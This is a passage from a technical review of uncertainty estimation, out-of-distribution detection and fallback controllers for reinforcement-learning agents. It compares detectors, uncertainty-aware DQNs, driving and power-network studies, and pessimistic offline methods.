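| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.737 |

UBOOD was nearly as good as the autoencoders at recognising rare states but clearly worse at recognising changed physics, as expected if the spread of values depends only on the input. On Ant it was worse than guessing. The test of rare states mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, because Prashant and colleagues chose rare states that also had unpredictable outcomes. The agents were actor-critics, which train a policy alongside a value estimate, and the comparison left out UBOOD's bootstrap versions, which had worked much better than dropout. DropConnect, another method based on value, scored 0.750 on CartPole with changed physics, slightly above the autoencoders.

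Transition detectors can also miss changes that show up only across several steps. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with random noise in their observations, then kept the amount of noise the same but made each error resemble earlier ones, as a smudge on a camera lens might. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59 across three tasks because each individual step still looked normal. Their detector, DEXTER, looks for patterns over ten-step windows and scored higher in 17 of the 18 settings. PEDM did better on severe changes to CartPole's physics and actions, scoring between 0.90 and 1.0 while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71.

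### Raising the alarm in time

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare transition detectors with detectors of input density, which measure how rare an observation is regardless of how the agent got there. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a DQN that had learned LunarLander. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each episode.

Detector scores tend to drift during an episode even without a fault, so comparing scores from before and after a fault can make a detector look better than it is. The benchmark instead compares each score after the fault with the score at the same timestep in a matching fault-free episode. This correction reduced one detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539, where guessing would give 0.5. UBOOD's evaluation pooled states from whole episodes, so drift could have affected its results too.

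PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874. A density detector averaged 0.730, and disagreement between next-state predictors averaged 0.720. The best detector depended on the fault, and a high AUROC did not guarantee a prompt alarm. In the table, a delay of 334 steps, the maximum, means the alarm did not go off during the episode.

| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
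|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in all observations | Density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Engine control that sticks | Density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Each movement larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movement that grows gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Changed movement after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

PEDM was slow because its threshold was the highest score in a set of fault-free data. Its scores rose after a fault but seldom passed that level. For the larger movements, a detector based on simple statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but raised the alarm after 27 steps on average, so choosing a detector by AUROC alone would have delayed the alarm by 270 steps.

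*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is the later and larger comparison, covering fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each environment. Its new detector, ACTI, compares how probable a transition is forwards with how probable it is in reverse, then measures how far the result is from normal for that timestep and averages over the last 20 steps. The AUROC figures for the three environments with DQN agents were as follows.

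| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout (MinAtar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.909 |
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.805 |
| Disagreement between next-state predictors | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Input density | 0.816 | 0.696 | 0.693 |

Mittag and colleagues recommend dropping the reverse comparison, because a version that used only the forward probability had a similar AUROC and raised alarms sooner. Most of ACTI's measured gain came from averaging over time. Averaging might also help when the signal is disagreement between Q-value heads, but none of the fifteen detectors uses Q-values, so it is unknown how a bootstrapped DQN would rank.

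None of these detectors changes what the agent does. An agent that crashes in 80% of the altered episodes will crash just as often with a perfect detector attached, unless the alarm triggers something else, such as a handover to a person. The benchmark applied three of the four faults behind the ACTI figures to recordings of normal episodes, so the agent never acted on the corrupted observations. High scores on these faults are evidence that a detector can recognise a broken sensor, but they don't show whether the agent could have coped with one.

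## Four methods tested under growing perturbation

To study detection and behaviour together, Charpentier and colleagues built four DQNs that estimate uncertainty in different ways, then recorded reward and uncertainty as they altered the environment more and more. One DQN uses dropout, one an ensemble, one deep kernel learning and one an evidential network. The last two need only one pass through one network and base their uncertainty on how far a state is from the training data.

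### Dropout and ensemble DQNs

The dropout DQN makes 80 passes at a dropout rate of 0.2, and the ensemble consists of 80 separately trained networks. For each action, every pass or network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the return. The variance of the 80 means is the epistemic uncertainty, and the average of the 80 standard deviations is the aleatoric uncertainty. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the TD target $y$ under a Gaussian, which is, up to a constant,

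$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

A network can therefore lower its loss on unpredictable targets by raising $\sigma$.

### Deep kernel learning

This DQN replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process for each action. An encoder, made of ordinary network layers, first turns the state into 64 features $z$. A kernel $\kappa(z,z')$ then measures how similar two sets of features are, and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows. Comparing $z$ with every recorded state would be too slow, so the Gaussian process uses 80 inducing points, learned positions in feature space that stand in for the full dataset. The variance of the value is

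$$\mathrm{Var}(z)=\kappa(z,z)-k(z)^\top C\,k(z)$$

where $k(z)$ lists the similarities between $z$ and the inducing points, and the matrix $C$ depends on how similar those points are to one another. The first term is the prior variance and the second is the reduction due to data.

With a single noise-free data point and the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is distance, the variance is $1-\exp(-d^2)$. It is 0 at the data point, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Far from the data, the estimate returns to the prior. This DQN gives one variance per action and does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

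### Evidential networks

The evidential DQN adapts a design from *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021). It estimates how many observations each prediction is worth. An encoder turns the state into 16 features $z$. For each action, a linear layer predicts $\chi(z)$, the mean and mean square of the return. A normalizing flow, which is a network that represents a probability density, estimates how common such features were in training. Multiplying this density by a fixed constant gives the evidence $n(z)$, which acts as a count of observations. The DQN then averages its prediction with a prior:

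$$\chi_{\text{post}}=\frac{n_0\,\chi_0+n(z)\,\chi(z)}{n_0+n(z)}$$

The prior counts as one observation, $n_0=1$, with mean 0 and mean square 100. If the linear layer predicts a mean return of 50 and the evidence is 99, the final estimate is 49.5. If the evidence is 0.01, the estimate is about 0.5. The total evidence is fixed because a density must integrate to one, so raising it around recorded states lowers it elsewhere. Epistemic uncertainty is higher where there is less evidence.

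The prior mean can affect behaviour as well as uncertainty. In CartPole, the agent gains a point for every step the pole stays up, so a prior mean of 0 makes unfamiliar actions look bad. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a two-link arm up to a given height and loses a point for every step until it succeeds. The best possible value is therefore 0, so the same prior makes unfamiliar actions look attractive.

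### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, define a model as distance-aware if its uncertainty has the form

$$u(x)=v\left(d(x,\mathcal{X})\right)$$

where $d$ is the average distance from the input $x$ to the training inputs $\mathcal{X}$, and $v$ is an increasing function. For classification, they prove that if nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, the safest prediction gives every label equal probability. A model can only make that prediction in the right places if it can tell which inputs are unfamiliar.

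Ordinary ReLU networks need not have this property. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that when an input $x$ is multiplied by a large enough number $\delta$, the network reduces to a single affine function, $\delta Vx+a$. In a classifier, the gap between two labels' scores then usually grows in proportion to $\delta$. A gap of 0.5 gives the favoured label a probability of 0.62, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that such classifiers are almost always highly confident far from their data.

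This result does not carry over directly to an ensemble of DQNs, because Q-values are not probabilities. If two networks assign an action values of $2\delta$ and $3\delta$, their disagreement also grows with distance. But their slopes need not differ, so the networks may agree in some directions. Ensembles are therefore not guaranteed to be highly uncertain far from the data, but the theory does not imply that they will fail.

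The two distance-aware DQNs do have a guarantee for extreme states. As $\delta$ grows, the features $\delta Vx+a$ move ever further from the training features, so the Gaussian process returns to its prior variance and the evidence falls to zero. Charpentier and colleagues' proof assumes that the rows of $V$ are linearly independent. Their CartPole networks cannot meet this assumption, because $V$ has 64 rows but only four columns, one for each number in the state. However, the argument holds whenever $Vx$ is nonzero, which is a much weaker condition.

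At moderate distances there is no such guarantee, because the encoder, like BDQN's, may give a new state the same features as a familiar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls this feature collapse and shows that deep kernel learning encourages it, because the training objective includes a penalty that falls as the features line up. The paper tests whether uncertainty estimates from models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could identify pictures of house numbers. One model had an AUROC of 0.498 with an unconstrained encoder and 0.959 with a constrained one, though the encoders also differed in architecture.

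The constraint keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs:

$$L_1\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\,d(x,x')$$

Here $h$ is the encoder, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, while the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues enforce both bounds by limiting the size of the weights and adding each block's input to its output. Charpentier and colleagues use encoders that are plain stacks of layers followed by batch normalisation, without this constraint, so theory provides little basis for predicting how they will respond to moderate shifts.

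Even a perfect measure of distance from the data would not measure uncertainty about value. Osband and colleagues use a linear model to make this point about methods that reward an agent for visiting rare states. Suppose the value of a state with features $(x_1,x_2)$ is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the prior and noise variances are 1, and the agent has 99 labels at $(1,0)$. The variance of the value is then 0.09 at $(3,0)$ and 1 at $(0,1)$, although $(3,0)$ is further from the data. A distance-aware agent might flag a state whose value it can predict well.

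### The perturbations

Charpentier and colleagues trained each DQN with five random seeds on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. They saved 20 models during each training run and tested each model over ten episodes. To test detection, they replaced every state with Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. To test generalisation, they made three kinds of change, each at increasing strength $\epsilon$.

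| What changes | CartPole | Acrobot and LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| State | Readings multiplied by $1+x$, with $x$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon)$ | Same |
| Action | Force multiplied by $1+x$, with $x$ drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon)$ | Random action with probability $\epsilon/2$ |
| Transitions | Physical constants, such as lengths and masses, multiplied by $1+x$, with $x$ uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ | Same |

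The detection test is easy to pass without a neural network, so a low score is more informative than a high one. LunarLander's state includes two numbers, one per leg, that are 1 when the leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Gaussian noise almost never produces exactly 0 or 1, so checking them would give an AUROC of 1. In CartPole, the episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. About 79% of the noise states exceed this angle, so a rule that checks only the angle would have an AUROC of about 0.90.

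The perturbed states are harder to recognise. When the pole is nearly upright and still, its angle stays small even when tripled. If $1+x$ is negative, a pole leaning left appears to lean right, and the agent pushes the wrong way. Distance from the data cannot reveal this error, because the state looks familiar. At a strength of 1, $1+x$ is negative for about 16% of the values drawn.

### What happened to reward and uncertainty

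The dropout and ensemble DQNs detected pure noise poorly, while the two distance-aware DQNs had very high AUROC in most settings. Charpentier and colleagues plot these results but do not list the scores.

All four DQNs earned less reward as perturbations to states and actions grew stronger. The two distance-aware methods also became consistently more uncertain when states were perturbed. Perturbed actions were the hardest to detect because they leave the current state looking familiar, as changed dynamics do. When the physical constants changed, all four DQNs still earned high rewards if they sampled actions from their epistemic uncertainty, so low uncertainty would have been appropriate in that case.

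The evidential DQN's LunarLander videos illustrate the behaviour that Charpentier and colleagues want. At a state perturbation of 0.5, the lander did not crash, but its uncertainty rose as it moved away from the landing zone. At 2.0, it crashed, and its uncertainty was much higher, especially as it neared the ground.

The rate of false alarms depends on how strong the change is. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM, the detector that predicts the next state, by multiplying the lander's movements by a constant factor. As they raised this factor from 1.15 to 2.2, the AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927. An alarm set to catch 95% of the faulty steps would have flagged 70% of the normal steps at the smallest factor and 17% at the largest. Charpentier and colleagues report AUROC only for pure noise, so their results do not show how many false alarms their DQNs would raise under milder perturbations.

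During training, uncertainty fell only in the evidential DQN; in the others it rose or failed to settle. But CartPole's replay buffer held only 1,000 transitions, or five full-length episodes. Once it was full, the amount of data available for training stopped growing, so even an exact posterior based on the buffer might not have kept narrowing. Deep kernel learning still detected noise well, so detection did not require uncertainty to fall during training.

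### Sampling from the posterior or acting on the mean

Charpentier and colleagues compared two ways of choosing actions. Epistemic sampling is Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step. Aleatoric sampling draws a return for each action from its predicted return distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. Agents learned faster with epistemic sampling and earned clearly higher rewards with it under all three kinds of perturbation. Every agent in the perturbation tests had trained with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, so the difference in rewards came from how the agents chose actions at test time.

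Aleatoric sampling is a weak baseline because it makes an agent choose worse actions whenever returns are noisy. Suppose an agent has correctly estimated the values of two actions as 50 and 49, and the returns of each have a standard deviation of 5. Aleatoric sampling chooses the worse action 44% of the time, and more training does not reduce this. If the epistemic standard deviation is 0.5, epistemic sampling chooses the worse action 8% of the time, while an agent that acts on the mean never chooses it. Adding small random numbers to the Q-values would also beat aleatoric sampling here, even though those numbers are unrelated to the agent's epistemic uncertainty.

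The appendix compares the four methods with a plain DQN, which learned much more slowly on CartPole and had less stable test rewards on LunarLander. Every agent in this comparison used $\epsilon$-greedy exploration and none used its uncertainty to choose actions, so the four methods' advantage must have come from something else, such as averaging many networks or using a different loss. The comparison did not include the perturbed environments.

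The experiments therefore do not show that sampling from a posterior improves behaviour under distribution shift compared with acting on the mean. The epistemic POMDP argument offers a reason why some randomness might help in unfamiliar environments. Researchers could test this by running each saved model twice under the same perturbations, once with epistemic sampling and once taking the action with the highest mean value.

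### Why ensembles detect some shifts and miss others

The ensemble's failure on pure noise is surprising, because ensembles had detected the mirrored grid and many of the altered environments in the 2021 benchmark. The later study by Sedlmeier and colleagues, which used gradually altered grids and landing pads, differs from Charpentier and colleagues' work in several ways that might explain the conflicting results.

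| | Sedlmeier and colleagues | Charpentier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 10 heads on shared layers | 80 separate networks |
| Training data | Each head sees 70% or 100% | No bootstrap masks |
| Random priors | With and without | None |
| Output for each action | A value | A mean and a standard deviation |
| Shift | Start and goal positions, or landing pad | Every state replaced by noise |

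Ensemble size and bootstrapping are unlikely to explain the difference. Charpentier and colleagues tried 10, 20, 40 and 80 networks on CartPole and got similar results. In the grid, uncertainty rose under strong shifts even when every head had trained on all the data. Random priors may explain part of the difference. Sedlmeier and colleagues detected shifts without them, but adding priors raised the scores on LunarLander.

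The kind of shift probably matters more. In the grid, a goal in a new place switches on inputs that were always zero in training, and the untrained weights on those inputs act much like a random prior. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' LunarLander, the state includes the landing pad's coordinates, which move outside their training range. CartPole has no input that is always zero in training, so the noise states cannot activate untrained weights.

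This cannot be the whole explanation, because Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro found that an ensemble using the same four inputs could detect a longer pole in CartPole. In the episode they plotted, disagreement among its members exceeded the alarm threshold from the first few steps.

The likelihood loss is another possible cause. It divides the effect of an error on the predicted mean by $\sigma^2$, so an error has one twenty-fifth of the effect when $\sigma$ is 5 as when $\sigma$ is 1. Different networks' predictions of noisy returns may therefore be slow to agree, even in familiar states. Sedlmeier and colleagues' dropout network used this kind of loss and detected shifts poorly, while their bootstrap heads output only a value, so their comparison of dropout with ensembles is also partly a comparison of two losses.

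Separate networks can also disagree about the overall level of the Q-values. Suppose one network overestimates every value by 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, its TD target is too high by 9.9, which leaves an error of only 0.1 for training to correct. States where the episode ends provide a fixed reference, because their targets contain no estimate of later rewards. A good CartPole agent seldom lets the pole fall, so it sees few such states, whereas every successful episode in the grid ends at the goal. Separate CartPole networks could therefore disagree widely even in familiar states, which would make any extra disagreement caused by noise hard to detect.

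Neither study tested this explanation or the effect of the loss. Retraining the CartPole ensemble with squared error would show whether the loss matters. Subtracting each network's average Q-value before measuring disagreement would show whether differences in those averages had hidden the ensemble's response to noise.

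## Acting on uncertainty: pessimistic values and fallback controllers

An uncertainty estimate makes an agent cautious only if some rule connects it to the agent's actions. One such rule chooses the action whose value has the highest lower confidence bound. Another switches to a simpler controller whenever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The two rules can respond in opposite ways to the same unfamiliar situation.

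### Lower bounds and thresholds

An agent that uses a lower confidence bound takes the action with the highest

$$\mu(s,a) - \kappa\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the action's Q-value across the ensemble, and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. An agent with a fallback controller picks the action with the highest mean, but gives up control if $\sigma$ for that action exceeds a threshold. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry, $\kappa$ is 1 and the threshold is 2.

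| Situation | Value of braking | Value of overtaking | Lower bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only overtaking is unfamiliar | 8 ± 0.5 | 9 ± 4 | Brakes (7.5 against 5) | Hands over |
| Everything is unfamiliar | 6 ± 4 | 9 ± 4 | Overtakes (5 against 2) | Hands over |

The lower bound changes the agent's choice only if some actions are more uncertain than others. If all actions are equally uncertain, it subtracts the same amount from each action's value, and the car overtakes just as it would have without the penalty. This helps if the disagreement is harmless, as when new paint on the walls shifts all the values together, but not if the whole situation is dangerous. The threshold stops the car in both the harmless and the dangerous case.

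A designer who knows the fallback's value can combine the two rules by treating the fallback as one more action. If stopping has a value of 4, the car in the second row overtakes when $\kappa$ is 1, because the lower bound for overtaking is 5, and stops when $\kappa$ is 2, because that bound drops to 1. In practice, designers seldom know the fallback's value, and a DQN's error bars may be too wide or too narrow, so they tune $\kappa$ or the threshold by experiment.

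### A truck on the highway

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained ten DQNs with random priors to drive a simulated truck. The truck travels at up to 25 m/s on a one-way, three-lane highway, among 25 cars with preferred speeds between 15 and 35 m/s. Every second the agent chooses whether to speed up, hold its speed or brake gently, and whether to change lanes. It can also brake hard. It earns up to one point per second for driving fast and loses ten for a collision.

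Hoel and colleagues take the uncertainty from the Q-networks themselves and measure it by the coefficient of variation, $c_v = \sigma/\mu$. For the chosen actions in normal traffic, $c_v$ settled at about 0.01, and they set the threshold at 0.02. The trained agent discards every action whose $c_v$ exceeds the threshold and takes the one with the highest mean among the rest. If none remain, it brakes hard. In the lorry example, a filter of this kind would brake in the first row and hand over in the second.

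Further tests used situations that never occurred in training. In one, a car has stopped in the truck's lane, 300 metres ahead, and slower traffic blocks the next lane. An ordinary DQN braked too late and hit the car. The ensemble's mean values also favoured keeping speed, but its uncertainty passed the threshold as soon as the car came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked hard. At 4 m/s² it needs 78 metres to stop from full speed, so it had enough room. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² would have taken 312 metres.

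In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the lane the truck would have used to overtake. The DQN changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also rated the lane change highest, but $c_v$ for that action was above 0.025, so the truck stayed in its lane and braked gently until the car had passed. With oncoming traffic, $c_v$ exceeded 0.2, ten times the threshold. These are individual demonstrations, so they give no collision rates.

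### Collision rates at intersections

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) counted collisions for a similar ensemble. The agent drives a car across one or two streams of traffic and decides whether to go, give way or follow another car. In normal traffic, $c_v$ for the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set the threshold at 0.2.

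The rule prevented every collision in 100 test episodes that resembled training, although with so few episodes the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%. The other cars' preferred speeds were 8 to 12 m/s in training. When Hoel and colleagues raised them to as much as 20 m/s, the rule prevented most of the collisions, and the share of episodes that triggered it grew with the speed.

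Part of the improvement may come from the fallback's greater braking ability. The fallback can brake at 10 m/s² with no limit on how abruptly it does so, while the agent's own actions are limited to 5 m/s² and must change smoothly. A fairer comparison would give the agent the same braking ability.

The coefficient of variation is also a risky measure in this task, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an action with a mean value of 0.9 passes the threshold, but one with a mean of 0.3 fails. If the mean is negative, the ratio is also negative and passes any positive threshold. Applied literally, the rule could reject a promising but uncertain action and then accept one whose negative mean predicts a collision.

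Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, avoid this problem by using the variance:

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a \mu(s,a) & \text{if } \sigma^2(s,a) < \sigma_e^2 \text{ for that action} \\ \text{backup action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\sigma_e^2$ then depends on the scale of the rewards. The truck in this study must cross a busy road where buildings hide some of the traffic and the other cars never brake for the truck. The backup stops the truck before the intersection if there is still room. Otherwise it takes the agent's own action, so an alarm that comes too late does not change what the truck does.

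Each agent was trained with five random seeds and tested on 1,000 episodes with the same kind of traffic as in training. One agent is an ensemble of DQNs with random priors. Another, called EQN, is an ensemble of quantile networks and can have separate thresholds for uncertainty due to chance and for epistemic uncertainty.

| Agent | Rule | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
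| DQN ensemble | None | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| EQN | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | Chance threshold of 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | Chance threshold of 1.5, epistemic threshold of 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| EQN | Chance threshold of 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Much of the improvement over the DQN appears before any rule applies. The epistemic threshold then removes the last three collisions per thousand and adds 1.7 seconds per crossing. A stricter chance threshold also removes them but adds 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that the agents seldom met some dangerous situations in training, so the networks' estimates for them still differ.

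For the shifted tests, Hoel and colleagues started the truck near the intersection, in clear view of the traffic, and raised the cars' top speed from 15 to 25 m/s. Without the rule, the DQN ensemble's collisions increased significantly with speed. A strict enough threshold cut collisions almost to zero, but more episodes timed out before the truck had crossed. EQN's epistemic threshold also stopped collisions from rising with speed. These rates are plotted in the paper, without exact values.

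A truck that always stopped would have almost no collisions and would never cross, so the collision rate must be read together with the timeouts. The shift is also easy to detect, because the agent receives each car's speed as an input. A check for inputs outside their training range would catch the faster cars here, and the stopped and speeding cars on the highway. None of the three studies includes such a check as a comparison, or tests a lower confidence bound.

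The quality of the uncertainty estimates mattered more under shift than in normal traffic. Changing the scale of the random priors or the number of networks had a fairly small effect on collisions at familiar speeds. At higher speeds, if the priors were small or there were too few networks, the ensemble's networks disagreed too little to trigger the fallback controller.

### Risks the agent already knows about

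An epistemic threshold does not help if the agent's predicted returns already account for a risk and the risky action still has the highest average return. In a version of the task with sparse traffic, a quantile agent trained to maximise its average return drove through at full speed and crashed in 10.8% of episodes. Its predicted returns included the possibility of a crash. The reward is 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision, discounted by 5% for every second, so crossing in 15.8 seconds with that crash rate returns about 3.5 on average, while slowing down and crossing safely in 24 seconds returns 2.9.

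Hoel and colleagues instead trained the agent to maximise the average of the worst half of its possible returns, a measure called conditional value at risk. Collisions fell to 0.1%, and the average crossing took 24.0 seconds.

### How to judge a fallback rule

A fallback rule can appear to work well because it switches at the right moments or because the fallback controller is better than the agent. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, reports results from September 2026 that could have either explanation. The agent runs a simulated electricity network with 907 connection points by setting generator output, battery charging and a transformer's position. It pays for energy and incurs a separate constraint cost when voltages or loads exceed their limits.

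The agent is an actor-critic in which a policy network proposes an action and six critic networks estimate the distribution of returns that would follow. The critics form a quantile ensemble, and the uncertainty estimate is the ensemble's epistemic term for the proposed action, with dropout adding further variation.

Above the threshold, an optimisation program takes control. It uses a physical model of the network to find the cheapest settings for the current hour that stay within the network's limits.

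Zhang sets the threshold using "critical" states, in which the agent's long-run reward or constraint cost is much worse than a reference policy's. For a 10% miss rate, the threshold is the value that 90% of these states exceed. This limits missed failures, but not how often the fallback runs when the agent would have managed well. UBOOD's threshold comes from familiar states, so it limits false alarms instead. Zhang's critical states come from artificial changes to demand, solar output and prices, so the miss rate may differ under other shifts.

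At the 10% setting, the fallback ran in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the critical constraint-cost gap (the agent's excess cost over the reference policy in critical states). At 20%, it ran in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the gap.

Judging these figures requires knowing what the fallback would achieve without the uncertainty estimate. Let $h$ be the share of episodes handed over and $f$ the share of the gap that the fallback would remove if it ran all the time. Handing over the same number of episodes at random would remove $hf$ of the gap on average. Zhang's main results include neither an always-on fallback nor random handover, but the published figures put limits on both. If the fallback never makes an episode worse, $f$ must be at least 94%, because running it in only some episodes already removed 94% of the gap. The comparison below also assumes that each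 handover lasts a whole episode.

| Miss rate | Episodes handed over | Gap removed by the rule | Gap removed by random handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% | 71% to 76% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% | 58% to 62% |

On these assumptions the critics' uncertainty helps, but most of the 94% comes from using the fallback so often. Moving from the 20% setting to the 10% setting sends another 14.3% of episodes to the fallback but removes only another 6% of the gap, so the added episodes had less than half the average excess cost. This also suggests that the uncertainty ranked episodes with more excess cost higher.

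Zhang also ranked shifted episodes by uncertainty and handed a growing share to the fallback controller, starting with the most uncertain. The cost of the worst episodes fell steadily. But it would also fall with random handovers if the fallback is better than the agent, so the result supports the uncertainty ranking only to the extent that the cost is lower than with the same share of random handovers.

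Using the fallback all the time would be a serious alternative to the learned agent. An offline controller that plans ahead with a model of the network met every limit in the episodes tested, so the learned agent's main advantage is speed. If the optimiser must run in three quarters of episodes anyway, the agent may save little time. How often the fallback should run also depends on how many of the test episodes are abnormal, since a rate that suits a week of storms would be too high for an ordinary month.

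Zhang's better evidence for the uncertainty estimate is that it predicts harm. Simple measures of state rarity detected shifted episodes about as well as the critics' uncertainty did, with AUROCs of 0.967 to 0.977 against 0.971 to 0.986. But the critics' uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the excess constraint cost, while the rarity measures' correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22 with the loss of reward and at most 0.11 with the excess cost. A fallback rule needs to find the episodes in which the agent will do badly, and rarity alone predicted those poorly.

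### Asking a language model for help

The fallback can also be a more general system. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, April 2026), a trained agent consults a language model when it is uncertain. The agent must cross a frozen lake, a square grid with holes in the ice, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. Its policy, trained with PPO, chooses among four moves. The language models come from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt describes the nearby squares and includes the agent's preferred move as an "autopilot" suggestion.

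The uncertainty comes from the policy, not from Q-values. Monteiro and colleagues run the policy 100 times with different dropout masks, giving action probabilities $p_i$ with average $\bar p$, and add an epistemic term to an aleatoric one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\Vert\,\bar p) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{H}(p_i) = \mathcal{H}(\bar p)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which is highest when all the moves are equally likely. Since the sum is the entropy of the average probabilities, distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't affect when the agent asks for help. The entropy can also be high because several moves are equally good, even if their values are well estimated. If going right and going down are equally good and the policy picks each half the time, the entropy is 0.69, high enough to trigger many of the thresholds used. An ensemble of Q-networks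 could show no uncertainty in the same position, because all its members might estimate the value of both moves as 0.9.

Help from a language model made almost no difference on new maps of the size used in training. The agent averaged 0.93 on 6 by 6 maps and 0.79 on 8 by 8 maps, both alone and with the largest model. A 3-billion-parameter model, however, lowered the 8 by 8 average to 0.71.

The gains came when an agent trained on 8 by 8 maps had to play smaller ones.

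| Map size | Agent alone | With the 32-billion model | With the 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

But in all these tests, the agent consulted the language model on every move. The uncertainty never separated the moves that needed help from those that did not, so the scores are those of an always-on fallback. On a separate set of 7 by 7 maps used for tuning, the agent never consulted the 32-billion-parameter model and scored zero. The threshold thus seems to have turned the fallback on or off for the whole task rather than for individual moves.

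Monteiro and colleagues attribute the gains to combining the policy with the language model, because the language models scored close to zero when they played alone. But those tests used maps of the size seen in training. Running the language model alone on the smaller maps, with and without the autopilot suggestion, would show whether a policy that scores zero on those maps contributes anything.

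### Pessimism when learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning uses lower confidence bounds differently, to change what the agent learns. Suppose a factory's records come from an operator who always replaced machines early. The records contain no examples of running a badly worn machine, so an agent that learns from them has to guess the value of doing so. If its guess is too high, it cannot correct it by trying the action.

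SAC-N, an offline method, trains $N$ critics alongside a policy and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target. Leaving out a bonus for varied actions, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i} Q_i(s',a')$$

where the policy chooses $a'$. If the critics' estimates follow a Gaussian distribution, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the minimum acts as a lower confidence bound. Say the critics value running the worn machine at 30 with a standard deviation of 20, and replacing it at 25 with a standard deviation of 1. The minimum of ten averages about −1 for running it and 23 for replacing it. The number of critics also sets the degree of pessimism: the lowest of two is only 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of a hundred is 2.5 below.

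*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published in April 2026, generalises this method. SAC-N takes the minimum separately for each action, so it can combine low values from different critics. Suppose one critic gives two actions the values 10 and 2, another gives them 2 and 10, and the policy picks each action half the time. SAC-N uses a value of 2 for both actions, which makes the policy's value 2, although it is 6 under either critic alone.

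The new method, ERSAC, defines a set of plausible value vectors, each containing one value per action, and finds the vector that is worst for the current policy. SAC-N corresponds to a box-shaped set. A set made from weighted averages of the critics' vectors, called their convex hull, gives the correct answer of 6 in the example. With an ellipsoid, the worst case has a simple form,

$$\bar q_\pi - \Upsilon\,\sigma_\pi$$

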